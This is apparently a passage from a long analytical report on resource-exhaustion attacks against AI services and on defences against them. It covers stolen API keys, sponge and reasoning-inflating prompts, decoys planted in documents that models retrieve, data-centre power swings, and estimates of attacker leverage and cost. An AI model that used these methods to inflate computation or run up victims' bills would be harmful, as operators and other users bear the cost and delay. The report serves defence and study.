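Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and Google also sells the cloud services that thieves abuse. These companies have records that outsiders never see, but they also benefit when customers worry. A company with a $1 million bill is also more likely to call in investigators than one that lost $200, so the published cases show how large losses can become, but not what a typical victim loses.

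The $1 million bills, the 500,000 calls and the $60 subscription all come from the same Google and Mandiant report, so wide press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. The Jet Night victim may also be one of the organisations whose charges reached $1 million, so adding these figures could count the same loss twice.

Some retellings claim more than the findings support. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the passages it quotes do not support this. At the average rate in the Jet Night case, reaching $100,000 would have taken about 48 minutes. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports a warning from the security company ESET that large South African banks and telecoms firms have become primary targets. But in the same article, an ESET engineer says that LLMjacking is still a niche crime and that there is little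 data from South Africa.

Criminals' figures can be even less reliable. The control panel of the NadMesh botnet showed 17,700 total installations but 95,700 in the past 24 hours. It listed 16 active machines in one place and 12 in another. It consistently showed 3,811 stolen keys for Amazon's cloud, but XLab's only source for that number was the operator.

Evidence from CrowdStrike suggests that not all thieves only want useful computation. It distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which attackers deliberately run up a victim's AI bill to cause financial harm. Shivam reports that cost harvesting was the most common technique in MITRE's Impact category. That category made up 8 per cent of the techniques CrowdStrike observed, so cost harvesting made up at most 8 per cent.

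The classification also depends on judging the attacker's intent, which may not be clear from the traffic. In CrowdStrike's detailed example, the thief appeared to be passing on requests from paying customers, and the victim's bill was a by-product of that business. Shivam describes no case of someone running up a bill purely to do damage, although CrowdStrike may well have counted such cases.

### Whether thieves use crafted inputs

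These incidents are strong evidence that criminals target AI hardware and accounts. When the way in is known, they used missing passwords, unpatched software, leaked keys or false accounts. None of the published reports describes a sponge example or a prompt tuned to keep a model from stopping or a decoy problem for a reasoning model.

The thieves would have had little reason to use an attack that makes a model use more energy per request. A cryptocurrency miner doesn't need the victim's model. A reseller's customers want good answers, and needlessly long ones would keep them waiting and use up the stolen allowance sooner. Even someone who wanted to run up a bill with a stolen key could send more ordinary requests.

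Crafted inputs would be more useful to someone who can reach a model only as an ordinary user, but incident reports are a poor way to detect such attacks. Investigators look for malware, unfamiliar logins and stolen keys, and a crafted prompt sent from a valid account involves none of these. An operator who noticed the long answer could easily mistake it for ordinary overthinking by the model. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

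The closest practice in Google's findings is using a company's customer-support chatbot for unrelated work, such as writing code, at the company's expense. People who do this want the answer, and they can get it with ordinary requests.

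## What the attacks cost in energy and money, and who pays

The extra electricity that an attack uses depends on three numbers:

extra energy = N × e × (A − 1)

N is the number of attacked requests, e is the energy an ordinary request uses, and A is the energy amplification factor. Laboratory studies mostly report A, often measured in tokens instead of joules, so estimating the energy in kilowatt-hours also requires N, e and several assumptions.

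### A million attacked requests

Google measured e for its Gemini Apps assistant. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The AI chips took 0.14 watt-hours of that, and the host computers' processors and memory took 0.06. Idle machines held in reserve and overhead such as cooling took 0.02 each. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates roughly 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o.

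A reasonable value for A is 6.5, the middle of the range that ReasoningBomb reports for its puzzles compared with benign queries. A million ordinary prompts would then use 240 kilowatt-hours and a million attacked ones 1,560. The extra 1,320 kilowatt-hours would cost $132 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large data centre that draws 946 megawatts around the clock uses about 22.7 gigawatt-hours a day. A million attacked prompts a day would add 0.006 per cent to that, or about five seconds' worth of the data centre's use. Adding 1 per cent would take about 172 million attacked prompts a day.

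This estimate assumes that every attack works, that the servers have spare capacity, and that energy rises in proportion to tokens. It also treats the median as the mean, although a few very long requests can raise the mean well above the median. The baseline may be out of date too. Fast Company Middle East reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked 1,138 prompts he typed into the coding agent Claude Code because he suspected that figures like Google's no longer reflected how people use AI.

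Another way to estimate the energy is to multiply the number of extra tokens by the energy each one takes. OverThink's decoys added about 7,000 reasoning tokens to each of o1's answers. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that each additional output token took about 1.72 joules, while Ruf and Detyniecki's tests of one request at a time imply about 6.7 joules. Both figures are GPU readings, and Google's total is about 1.7 times the energy its AI chips used, so the totals below include a factor of 1.7.

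| Basis of the estimate | GPU energy added per request (Wh) | Total added per million requests (MWh) | Running time of a 946 MW data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median and a factor of 6.5 | – | 1.3 | 5 seconds |
| 7,000 tokens at 1.72 joules | 3.3 | 5.7 | 22 seconds |
| 7,000 tokens at 6.7 joules | 13 | 22 | 84 seconds |

None of these energy figures comes from o1, which could use much more energy per token. But even at ten times the highest estimate, a million attacked requests would add only about 1 per cent to the data centre's energy use for one day.

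### Why tokens do not convert directly into energy

Some of the energy a request uses does not depend on the length of the answer. If only the AI chips' share of a Gemini prompt's energy rose by a factor of 6.5, the prompt would use 1.01 watt-hours, 4.2 times the ordinary amount. Cooling the hotter chips would also take more energy.

Counting idle power can also overstate the energy an attack adds. Suppose a GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 250 watts for the 100 seconds it spends on an attacked answer. A meter records 25,000 joules, but the attack added only 15,000, because the GPU would have used the other 10,000 while idle.

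Batching has a larger effect. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares published figures for Llama 3.1 70B, which range from about 1 watt-hour per query in a benchmark to 0.04 watt-hours in a production-scale measurement. It concludes that estimates that ignore batching and other standard optimisations are 4 to 20 times too high. The last row of the table above is based on single requests, so it may be far too high for a busy server running a model of that size. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) also notes that how an operator configures a model changes the power draw and the average energy per token.

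Memory traffic can shift part of the cost to other people's requests. In their work on Fill and Squeeze, Wang and colleagues timed individual GPU operations and found that reading the KV cache took longer as users' combined requests filled more of it, while the time for other operations hardly changed. Recomputing the cache of an interrupted request produces no new tokens, so a token count doesn't include that work.

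### A server at its power limit

An attack can't make a server draw more power than its hardware allows. Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, model the work a data centre carries out as

work done = min(new work + waiting work, capacity of the running machines)

with all three quantities expressed per second. Power rises with the work done, so it stops rising when the machines reach capacity. Any further requests wait.

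Suppose eight GPUs draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load and complete ten useful answers a second, which comes to 560 joules each. If attack requests take up half the computing time, the server completes five useful answers a second, and the energy used per useful answer doubles to 1,120 joules. Total power draw stays the same, but the queue grows. If the operator responds by starting more machines, the maximum power draw rises, and electricity use rises with it.

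Below the limit, total power rises by a smaller percentage than the workload because only part of a data centre's power depends on the workload. In one example, Yu and colleagues assume that this part is 40 per cent. They also assume that 4 per cent of ordinary requests take 13.12 times their normal work, and that the attacker sends extra requests equal to 5 per cent of normal traffic. The workload then rises by 53.5 per cent and average power by 21.4 per cent. The inputs are illustrative, and 13.12 is the highest token factor reported for an attack on systems that retrieve documents.

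### Who pays for the extra work

Gu and colleagues recommend comparing the attacker's and victim's costs in the same unit, counting only the victim's additional cost and including the attacker's failed attempts. In money, the attacker's leverage is then

leverage = (N × s × v) / (F + N × a)

Here N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and v is the victim's extra cost for each success. F is the one-time cost of finding the attack, and a is what the attacker pays for each attempt.

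An attacker who pays by the token has little leverage, because the tokens cost the attacker much more than the electricity costs the provider. Wang and colleagues use prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At 1.72 to 6.7 joules per token, the GPU electricity for a million output tokens costs about 5 to 19 cents, so the attacker pays 8 to 31 times that amount. If the price also covers hardware and staff, the provider makes money on the attack.

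The attacker can still do harm cheaply by delaying other customers. The Fill and Squeeze attacks cost 42 to 95 cents per test run. Wang and colleagues claim a saving of 30 to 40 per cent over older attacks, but the version that uses plain prompts doesn't save that much. Compared with the cheapest older attack on each model, it cost 6 per cent less on Qwen, about 1 per cent less on Gemma and 12 per cent more on DeepSeek.

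With a flat-rate subscription, extra requests cost the attacker nothing until the account reaches a usage limit. An account that requests 100 answers of 32,000 tokens a day would use $144 worth of tokens in 30 days at $1.50 per million, against a subscription price of perhaps $20. The provider pays the difference, or the full amount if the service is free, although its electricity for those answers would cost only about 15 to 60 cents a day.

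Injected content lets an attacker impose much higher costs relative to their own spending, because other people send the requests. If a decoy in a document adds 7,000 output tokens each time an application reads it, each reading adds about one cent to the bill at the same price. A million readings would add $10,500, and the attacker would pay none of it. The application's owner normally pays, or the user if the application runs on the user's own API key. However, the attacker can't control how often an application retrieves the document, and the decoy adds no cost if the document is never retrieved.

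People who run a model on their own hardware pay for the electricity, but the amounts are small. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 98.6 joules per prompt for a model with half a billion parameters and 3,590 joules for a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning mode on. The larger figure is about one watt-hour, which costs a hundredth of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The GPU drew 124 watts running that model, so an attacker who kept it busy all day would use about 3 kilowatt-hours, or 30 cents of electricity. The owner's main loss is the use of the machine. If the device is a battery-powered robot or sensor, the attack also drains the battery, and the device may stop before finishing its job.

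### The cost of finding an attack

The cost F depends on the attacker's method. Wang and colleagues distinguish between tuning a prompt on one's own GPU, searching for one by sending queries to a paid service, and writing a plain request for a long answer. They calculate that plain requests cost 100 to 500 times less than optimised prompts. The paper is inconsistent about how well plain requests work. Wang and colleagues describe the output lengths as comparable in the text, but in a figure caption they describe the optimised prompts' output as significantly longer.

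Their formula for the cost of tuning a prompt on the attacker's own GPU counts only electricity. Running a 300-watt GPU for an hour uses about 3 cents of electricity, but renting a data-centre GPU for that hour might cost $3. Neither figure includes the attacker's time.

Searching for an attack by querying a model can cost more. EOGen, the genetic search for short prompts, takes about 10,000 queries. If every answer ran to 4,096 tokens, at $1.50 per million tokens, the search would cost about $61. An attacker who then used the prompt from a paid account would still pay for every answer. If finding a decoy for a document cost the same, the victims' extra charges would exceed the cost of the search after about 5,900 readings of the document.

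Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to cause an accident may be willing to spend a great deal to delay a single decision by a vehicle.

### When a higher cost becomes a failure

An attack can multiply the work of one part of a system without causing any noticeable harm. If the parts run one after another, Gu and colleagues give the factor for the whole system as

A_total = 1 + f × (A − 1)

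where f is the attacked part's normal share of the running time. An attack called SlowTrack slowed a vehicle's object tracking by a factor of 453.8 but its whole camera system by only 28.4. By this formula, tracking normally takes about 6 per cent of the time.

The outcome also depends on how much spare time the system has. If it normally takes time T and must finish within time D, it misses the deadline only if

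A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a system normally takes 2 seconds and spends half of that time in the attacked part, the attack must slow that part by more than a factor of 9 to make the system miss a 10-second deadline. With a 3-second deadline, a slowdown of more than a factor of 2 is enough.

Existing caps may keep an attack below that threshold, but many are too high. Gu and colleagues report that, in the NMTSloth study, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. A lower cap prevents the delay but can cut off answers or reject requests. Spending limits can also harm ordinary users, who may lose service if an attack uses up the month's budget.

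Small overloads can also accumulate. SlowTrack raised the average number of objects that one tracker kept in memory from 20.5 to about 1,678, so false objects from earlier frames slowed down later ones. Server queues build up in the same way. If an attack raises a server's workload to 10 per cent above its capacity for an hour, six minutes of work are left waiting. A server that normally runs at 90 per cent of capacity then needs another hour to clear the queue.

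What happens after a missed deadline depends on the system's design. In driving simulations, SlowTrack caused a crash rate of about 95 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. A vehicle that stopped safely whenever its vision system was late might avoid a collision but would still be out of service.

### Power swings in data centres

Rapid changes in a data centre's power draw can disrupt its service even if they add little to its total energy use. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) explains that operators often install more servers than their power supply could run at full load. They limit the servers' power when demand gets too high, and a circuit breaker cuts the supply if the draw exceeds the breaker's rating. A coordinated surge could therefore slow many servers or, if the limits acted too late, switch them off.

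*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who rents many GPUs under false identities and runs synchronised, inefficient training jobs on them. Each job alternates between computing at high power and waiting for data at low power, so synchronised jobs combine to produce one large swing in demand. In the paper's model, a data centre's demand swung by 58 per cent of its average when a single job carried all the AI work and by 12 per cent when many unrelated jobs shared it. Demand still swung by 29 per cent with three large jobs at similar frequencies and no attacker, so a large swing does not prove that an attack is under way.

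Crafted prompts are a poor way to cause such swings. Alexakis and colleagues treat the power used to answer queries as nearly constant because independent bursts average out. The relative fluctuation from N similar, independent requests shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 requests than with 100. To cause a large swing, an attacker would have to synchronise the computation for thousands of prompts, even though the server's queues and batches affect when each one runs.

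The team tested the principle, with permission, on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers, using ordinary processors because its GPUs were not yet available. Switching the load once a second changed the voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away by 0.2 volts from peak to trough, which the team calls modest. More serious effects appeared only in grid models, where swings of several megawatts push generators' controls to their limits.

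In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) examine much faster changes, at up to 6,000 cycles per second. They simulated a 1-megawatt local grid that got 90 per cent of its power from sources such as solar panels. In the worst case, with 1,000 GPUs perfectly synchronised, the distortion of the current reached 46.8 per cent and the grid became unstable. Alexakis and colleagues note that a data centre's own power electronics largely absorb such fast changes, which limits their effect on the wider grid.

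Yu and colleagues simulated an attack that sends demanding AI requests to a data centre on a small grid with a solar farm and a battery. They assumed that the requests could change the data centre's load by up to 15 per cent. In the case they examined in detail, neither the requests nor tampering with the solar farm's controls destabilised the grid alone, but the two together did, so the attacker would also need to break into the power equipment.

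Large, sudden changes in data-centre load happen without an attacker. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes how about 1.5 gigawatts of voltage-sensitive data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds in July 2024. This gives grid operators reason to worry about data centres changing their load at the same time, but it is not evidence that an attacker could make them do so.

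### Evidence of use outside research

Researchers' tests show that crafted inputs can work on commercial services such as Microsoft's translator. The incident reports on cryptojacking and LLMjacking contain no confirmed case of criminals using such inputs, but this can't be ruled out. Investigators would probably do best to look mainly at free and flat-rate services and at applications that read outside documents, because the attacker does not pay for each long answer there.

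## Defences that limit the work done for each request

In the paper that introduced sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues suggested that before releasing a model, operators measure how much time or energy ordinary inputs take, and then choose a cut-off. The system stops any request that exceeds the cut-off and returns an error message. The limit applies to every request, so operators do not need to recognise attacks.

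Shumailov and colleagues thought limiting the work done for each request would often be enough against attackers trying to drain a battery. A vehicle's vision system also has to respond in time, so they recommended designing it for the most demanding input and adding a fallback. Draft safety standards at the time called for a confused self-driving car to slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver.

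### Choosing the cut-off

A cut-off of C limits the amplification factor to C divided by the average for ordinary requests. A lower cut-off restricts attacks more but also stops more honest requests. Suppose ordinary answers average 200 tokens and the model has the same 1-in-200 probability of ending its answer at each step. The share of answers longer than C tokens is then

(1 − 1/200)^C

which gives these results:

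| Cut-off at | Tokens | Honest requests stopped per million | Highest possible token factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 919 | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,378 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 99.99th percentile | 1,837 | 100 | 9.2 |

Moving the cut-off from the 99.9th to the 99th percentile stops ten times as many honest requests but lowers the highest possible factor by only a third. The stopped requests waste little energy in this example, since a thousand of them use about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the 200 million that a million answers take. However, the errors affect people whose tasks need long answers, and some of them will send the request again.

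Answer lengths vary widely by task. In the ReasoningBomb tests, ten models averaged 1,158 tokens on short factual questions and 11,926 on competition mathematics. A single length limit high enough for the mathematics would let an attacker make a factual answer more than ten times its usual length. Separate limits for different tasks would reduce how far an attacker could lengthen an answer.

A cut-off also doesn't by itself limit a server's total load, which can reach the cut-off multiplied by the number of requests per second. This may explain why Li and colleagues found output limits so ineffective against ThinkTrap on their small server. They sent ten attack prompts a minute, which could demand up to 171 tokens a second with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 43 with a limit of 256, and 21 with a limit of 128. The server slowed down at the 256-token limit and remained stable at 128, which suggests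 it could generate between 21 and 43 tokens a second. A faster server could have coped with a higher limit.

### Limits on what enters a stage and what leaves it

A work budget limits the computation a system will do for one request or at one stage. Gu and colleagues point out that where the limit is placed affects what it protects. A limit on the items entering a demanding stage protects that stage, while a limit on the results leaving it usually protects only the next one.

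Some object detection software can limit how many boxes it returns. In the EVADE tests, a limit of 10 kept the output close to normal under attack. But the software applies that limit after it has compared the candidate boxes and removed duplicates, so the comparisons still take place. Limiting how many candidates enter that step would reduce the work, as would stopping the step once it had found enough boxes. With 20,000 candidates and a limit of 300 boxes, stopping early would take at most 6 million comparisons instead of about 200 million.

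The best measurements of an entry limit come from TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects between video frames. It limits how many objects enter each matching step, based on the 99th percentile of ordinary counts. Gu and colleagues report that under the SlowTrack attack, these limits alone cut tracking time on a small Nvidia computer from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Removing likely phantom objects as well cut it to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 per cent.

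TrackShield failed on a tracker that compares the appearance of every detected object before the limit applies. This comparison still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. TrackShield also doesn't restore the tracker's accuracy under attack. At its most aggressive setting, it lowered a standard accuracy score on ordinary video from 57 to 15. A simpler limit, tested against TrackFlood, removed nearly all the delay, but with one detector it let through only 42 per cent of the detections in unaltered video.

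### Budgets for answers, reasoning and agents

MITRE's catalogue lists three ways to make a generative model use more computation: long inputs, requests for extremely long outputs, and prompts that require complex reasoning. MITRE also runs a database that links attacks to countermeasures, but it did not yet include any for this technique. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists "unbounded consumption" among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its recommendations include limits on input size, request rates and running time.

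An output limit restricts how much work a language model does to write an answer, because each token takes one step. It doesn't restrict the work of reading the prompt, and it may not cover later answers in the same task.

| Limit | Work it restricts | Work it leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | Writing one answer | Reading the prompt and writing further answers |
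| Tool calls per task | The number of tool calls | The length of each call |
| Total tokens per task | All the model's steps in one task | Other tasks and the tools' own computation |

The output limit has to include reasoning tokens, or an attacker could prolong the hidden reasoning while keeping the visible answer short. If the limit interrupts the reasoning, the operator pays for the tokens and the user may get no answer. Some methods therefore try to shorten the reasoning. Concise CoT instructs the model to be concise, which cut responses by about 48 per cent. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's parameters, shortened reasoning on school-level problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough or seems unlikely to benefit from continuing. Gu and colleagues stress that only a limit enforced by the server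 guarantees a maximum. A model can ignore an instruction, and a malicious user may be able to remove it.

Miao and colleagues tested two such instructions against their own Chatter Attack on R1-7B, with these results on school-level problems:

| Situation | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99.4 |
| Attack, no defence | 13,346 | 70.4 |
| Attack, Concise CoT | 7,809 | 25.3 |
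| Attack, Chain of Draft | 5,088 | 34.6 |
| Attack, PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9 |

Chain of Draft also instructs the model to keep its reasoning short. It produced the shortest answers, but they were still 12 times as long as normal and only about a third were correct. PD3F works on the server, where it schedules requests by their estimated resource use and ends excessive outputs early. Its developers report that it let up to 500 per cent more users through under attack, but in this test it only halved the output.

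An agent needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each step. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per step, an agent could still produce almost 164,000 tokens in ten steps. In the main results for the attack through an agent's tools, ordinary tasks averaged 87 to 950 output tokens and attacked tasks averaged about 57,000 to 90,000. A limit of 10,000 tokens per task would have been more than ten times every ordinary average and would have cut the attacked output by 83 to 89 per cent. That limit would also stop many long programming jobs, so it would suit only simple tasks.

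If an agent can start other agents, they need to share one budget. Otherwise each new agent gets its own budget, and the attacker only has to make the agents keep calling one another. More generally, Gu and colleagues describe how an attacker can stay below the limit at every stage and still overload the whole system, so a defence has to track the total across all stages.

### Rate limits that count work

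Most rate limits count requests. Shumailov and colleagues noted that this doesn't protect a model from sponge examples. If a service allows 20 requests a minute and ordinary answers average 200 tokens, a user normally receives up to 4,000 tokens a minute. Under the same limit, an attacker who gets 16,384 tokens per answer can receive about 328,000 tokens a minute, 82 times as many.

A limit on work gives each user an allowance that refills at r units per second, up to a maximum of b. The system deducts the cost of each request, and a user with no allowance left has to wait. Over T seconds, one user can therefore consume no more than

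b + r × T

A rate limit can count tokens, and commercial providers commonly limit tokens per minute as well as requests. But writing a token takes far more energy than reading one, so a limit on energy use should count output tokens much more heavily. A limit designed to stop Fill and Squeeze would also have to count how much memory a request occupies and for how long. Since the length of an answer isn't known in advance, the system can deduct the maximum from the user's allowance at the start and return the unused part.

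A per-account limit stops one account from running many long answers, but an attacker with several accounts gets an allowance for each. The GateDrain attack makes devices send more pictures to a large cloud model. Bounded Escalation, a defence against it, adds a limit on the total work accepted from all untrusted users. Gu and colleagues report that when attackers used many identities, the total limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also turned away 52.1 per cent of legitimate cloud requests from users who had not proved their identity, up from 2.8 per cent. The small model answered those requests instead, and estimated accuracy across all honest users fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

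### Fair scheduling

A scheduler can also stop long requests from blocking short ones. Li and colleagues tested this on a server with eight AI processors running a 70-billion-parameter model. Their scheduler gave each request up to 1,024 tokens at a time. If the answer was unfinished, the server saved the intermediate results and returned the request to the queue. This kept the server usable during a ThinkTrap attack from one user.

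Honest users with long tasks waited longer, because an answer of 32,768 tokens needs 32 turns and the request may have to queue before each one. It is also unclear whether the server returned unfinished requests to the queue or ended them, because Li and colleagues describe it both ways. If it ended them, some of the benefit came from an ordinary output limit.

Sharing time equally between requests isn't the same as sharing it equally between users, because one user can send many requests. With equal shares for n honest users and k attacking accounts, the attacker gets

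k / (n + k)

of the server. One attacking account alongside 99 honest users gets 1 per cent, but 99 attacking accounts would get half. Li and colleagues likewise found that their scheduler became congested when several attackers sent long requests at once.

Fair scheduling protects other users from delay but doesn't necessarily save energy. If the server has spare capacity, it still completes the attacker's requests. An operator who wants to limit electricity use therefore also needs a work budget.

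### Caching and price

Caching stores an answer and returns it when the same request comes again, which prevents an attacker from using one prompt repeatedly. Shumailov and colleagues apparently encountered caching on Microsoft's translator, but their genetic algorithm still found new texts that were slow to translate. Changing a single character can get a request past a cache that looks for exact matches. Chat services can also reuse fewer answers, because the same question can need a different answer in each conversation.

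Charging by the token deters only attackers who pay for their own requests, so it does nothing against those who use stolen API keys or plant decoys in documents that a model reads for other users. A flat-rate subscription deters attackers only if it limits use.

### Detecting attacks by their text or length

Miao and colleagues compared various limits and detectors on a simulated service running R1-7B. The table shows some of them. The number of requests in progress indicates how congested the server was.

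| Defence | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Strict output limit | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limit on requests per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Priority by account reputation | 15.6 | 27.0 | 56.3 |
| Ending suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.0 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
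| Loop detection | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Overthinking detection | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

The strict output limit cut the extra requests in progress by about three-quarters, though Miao and colleagues emphasise that no defence fully stopped the attack. Priorities cut the extra wait for the first token by about three-quarters, and this is the kind of delay they are meant to reduce. Miao and colleagues still call priorities ineffective because the attack requests ran anyway.

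Some of the results are hard to explain. Loop detection flagged only 10 answers and led to bans for three accounts, but the number of requests in progress nearly halved. Ending answers early made congestion worse, which the team attributes to new attack requests taking up the freed capacity. But if requests arrive at a fixed rate, ending some early should leave fewer in progress. The table gives no margins of error, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance.

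A perplexity filter looks for unnatural text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of N tokens:

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gives to token i. Ordinary sentences score low and random strings score high. The filter suits attacks such as Engorgio, whose prompts look like gibberish, but it misses puzzles and plain requests written in normal language. An attacker can also hide a short string in a longer text. If a 20-token string has a perplexity of 10,000 and the 80-token question after it has a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt scores only about 40. Scoring short sections separately would reveal the string, but it would also flag more unusual names, codes and typing errors.

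Monitoring the output has other weaknesses. Li and colleagues checked answers for recurring sequences of four tokens, but their server still failed after several tens of ThinkTrap prompts because the answers repeated ideas in different words. Checking every answer also slowed the server from the start. The method should work better against LoopLLM, which makes a model repeat the same few tokens, but neither team tested that.

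Another language model can judge whether an answer shows excessive reasoning. In tests by Miao and colleagues, this judge missed up to 65.6 per cent of the attacked answers. It also checked each answer only after the model had finished it, when an attacked request had already used 10,000 to 15,000 output tokens. The judge could therefore help block an account but not save the energy spent on the answer. Gu and colleagues report that 98.7 per cent of ReasoningBomb's puzzles got past a detector that examined the output, and 98.4 per cent got past one that examined both input and output.

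If attacks are rare, even a good detector can flag more honest requests than attacks. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 900 attacks and flag 9,990 honest requests. An operator could reasonably slow the flagged requests or reduce the computation allowed for them, but blocking them would stop about 11 honest requests for every attack.

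### Training against attacks and cleaning the input

*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) tests two other defences on language models that stop early when their confidence in an answer is high. Its attack, WAFFLE, replaces words in a text so that the model uses more of its 12 layers. The paper scores the savings from stopping early, and a score near zero means that the model used almost every layer. The settings used in the main tests scored about 0.33 to 0.5 on ordinary text.

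Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, made the models hard to slow down but also removed almost all their savings. The score on ordinary text fell to 0.04, so an attacker had almost nothing left to take away. The researchers then made the models stop more readily. One regained a high score of 0.65, but its accuracy was only 53 per cent on a task with two possible answers. The others still saved very little.

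Cleaning the input with ChatGPT worked better. WAFFLE's changes often break subject-verb agreement, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to correct 50 altered texts from each of two datasets. The average number of layers used fell from 11.5 to 7.5 on one dataset and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other. Accuracy rose from 54 to 66 per cent and from 56 to 80 per cent, respectively. The grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference.

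Cleaning the text with ChatGPT can reverse the attack, but it isn't a practical way to save energy. BERT, the model under attack, is very small by current standards, and running a far larger model to correct the text would almost certainly use more energy than skipping a few BERT layers saves. Cleaning makes more sense when the cleaning model is much smaller than the one it protects.

Adversarial training has worked in other cases. Gu and colleagues describe a simpler version that trains the model on texts with randomly swapped or replaced words to defend against a related attack, SlowBERT. This lowered the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about where the model stops on ordinary text, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Another training method raised an attacked object detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames per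 second.

Operators can also clean pictures, for example by compressing or resizing them. DefQ, which uses the compression already built into a camera's software, restored early exits for at least 85 per cent of pictures attacked with DeepSloth. But attackers can take the cleaning into account when they design the picture. In the GateDrain tests, attackers who did so defeated all twelve simple cleaning methods, and at least 99.8 per cent of attacked pictures again went to the cloud. Gu and colleagues warn that most of the defences they reviewed have not been tested against such attackers.

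In the OverThink tests, paraphrasing documents worked better against decoys than removing irrelevant text. A paraphrase also doesn't depend on the user's question, so an operator can make it once, store it and use it for every later reader, while filtering for relevance has to run again for each new question.

### Repairing a tampered model

If an attacker has changed the model itself, cleaning the input doesn't help unless it removes a trigger the attack depends on. Limits on output or running time still work, because they apply no matter what causes the extra computation.

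The researchers who introduced sponge poisoning tried to repair poisoned image classifiers by training them to produce more zeros. On pictures of faces, the repaired models used less energy than clean ones. But for one traffic-sign model, the repair only reduced energy use from 96 to 91 per cent of what the model would need without zero-skipping, compared with 71 per cent for a clean model. A thorough repair took about as much training as building a new model.

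Pruning, which requires less computation, removes a network's less important weights, or whole units, after training. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models that recognise people's movements from phone sensors. Gu and colleagues, citing this study, report that pruning cut the energy overhead of sponge poisoning from about 4 times to about 1.3 times. Removing 10 per cent of the units lowered energy use and delay considerably while accuracy stayed about the same. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, especially when it removed whole units instead of single weights.

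The measurements are too weak to establish how well pruning repairs a model. Hasan and colleagues estimated energy use with software on a desktop computer, and some values were so small that the software recorded them as zero. They also describe the energy differences between runs as marginal. An overhead of 4 is far above the factors of up to 1.57 in the original sponge-poisoning tests, even though those tests simulated a zero-skipping chip and this computer had only an ordinary GPU. Pruning also made clean models use less energy, so part of the improvement does not come from removing the attack.

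### Hard questions that need long answers

The main objection to work budgets is that honest users also ask questions that take a lot of computation. Although Gu and colleagues accept that a token limit can cut off difficult but legitimate reasoning, they see an advantage over detection. An attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until a detector misses it, whereas the operator decides how many honest requests a limit will affect.

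A single limit on reasoning length is hard to set because some legitimate requests also need long reasoning. Competition mathematics problems averaged 11,926 tokens across ten models, and ReasoningBomb's puzzles averaged 18,759. A limit of 15,000 tokens would cut the puzzles' average by at least a fifth, but would also interrupt some of the legitimate mathematics. It would do almost nothing against the generic OverThink decoys, which added only about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning.

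Operators can make the limit less harmful by letting users request a larger budget, at a higher price or with a longer wait. This suits people who know their task is difficult. Attackers can also request the larger budget, so operators still have to limit each account's total use.

For applications that read outside documents, the operator could set the reasoning budget from the user's question before the model sees any retrieved text. o1 normally used about 570 reasoning tokens on the factual questions in the OverThink tests, and 7,150 under attack. A budget of 2,000 tokens would leave room for questions that need three times the usual reasoning, and would limit an attack to about 3.5 times normal token use, down from about 13. But some legitimate questions require long reasoning about a document, and an attacker could still make the application fail, because a model that spent its whole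 budget on the attacker's decoy might never answer the user.

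## Defences against hijacked servers and stolen keys

Limits on the work done for each request do little against an attacker who has stolen a key or hijacked a server. Operators have to rely on ordinary computer security at each step of the intrusion and on limits to what the attacker can spend.

### Closing the way in

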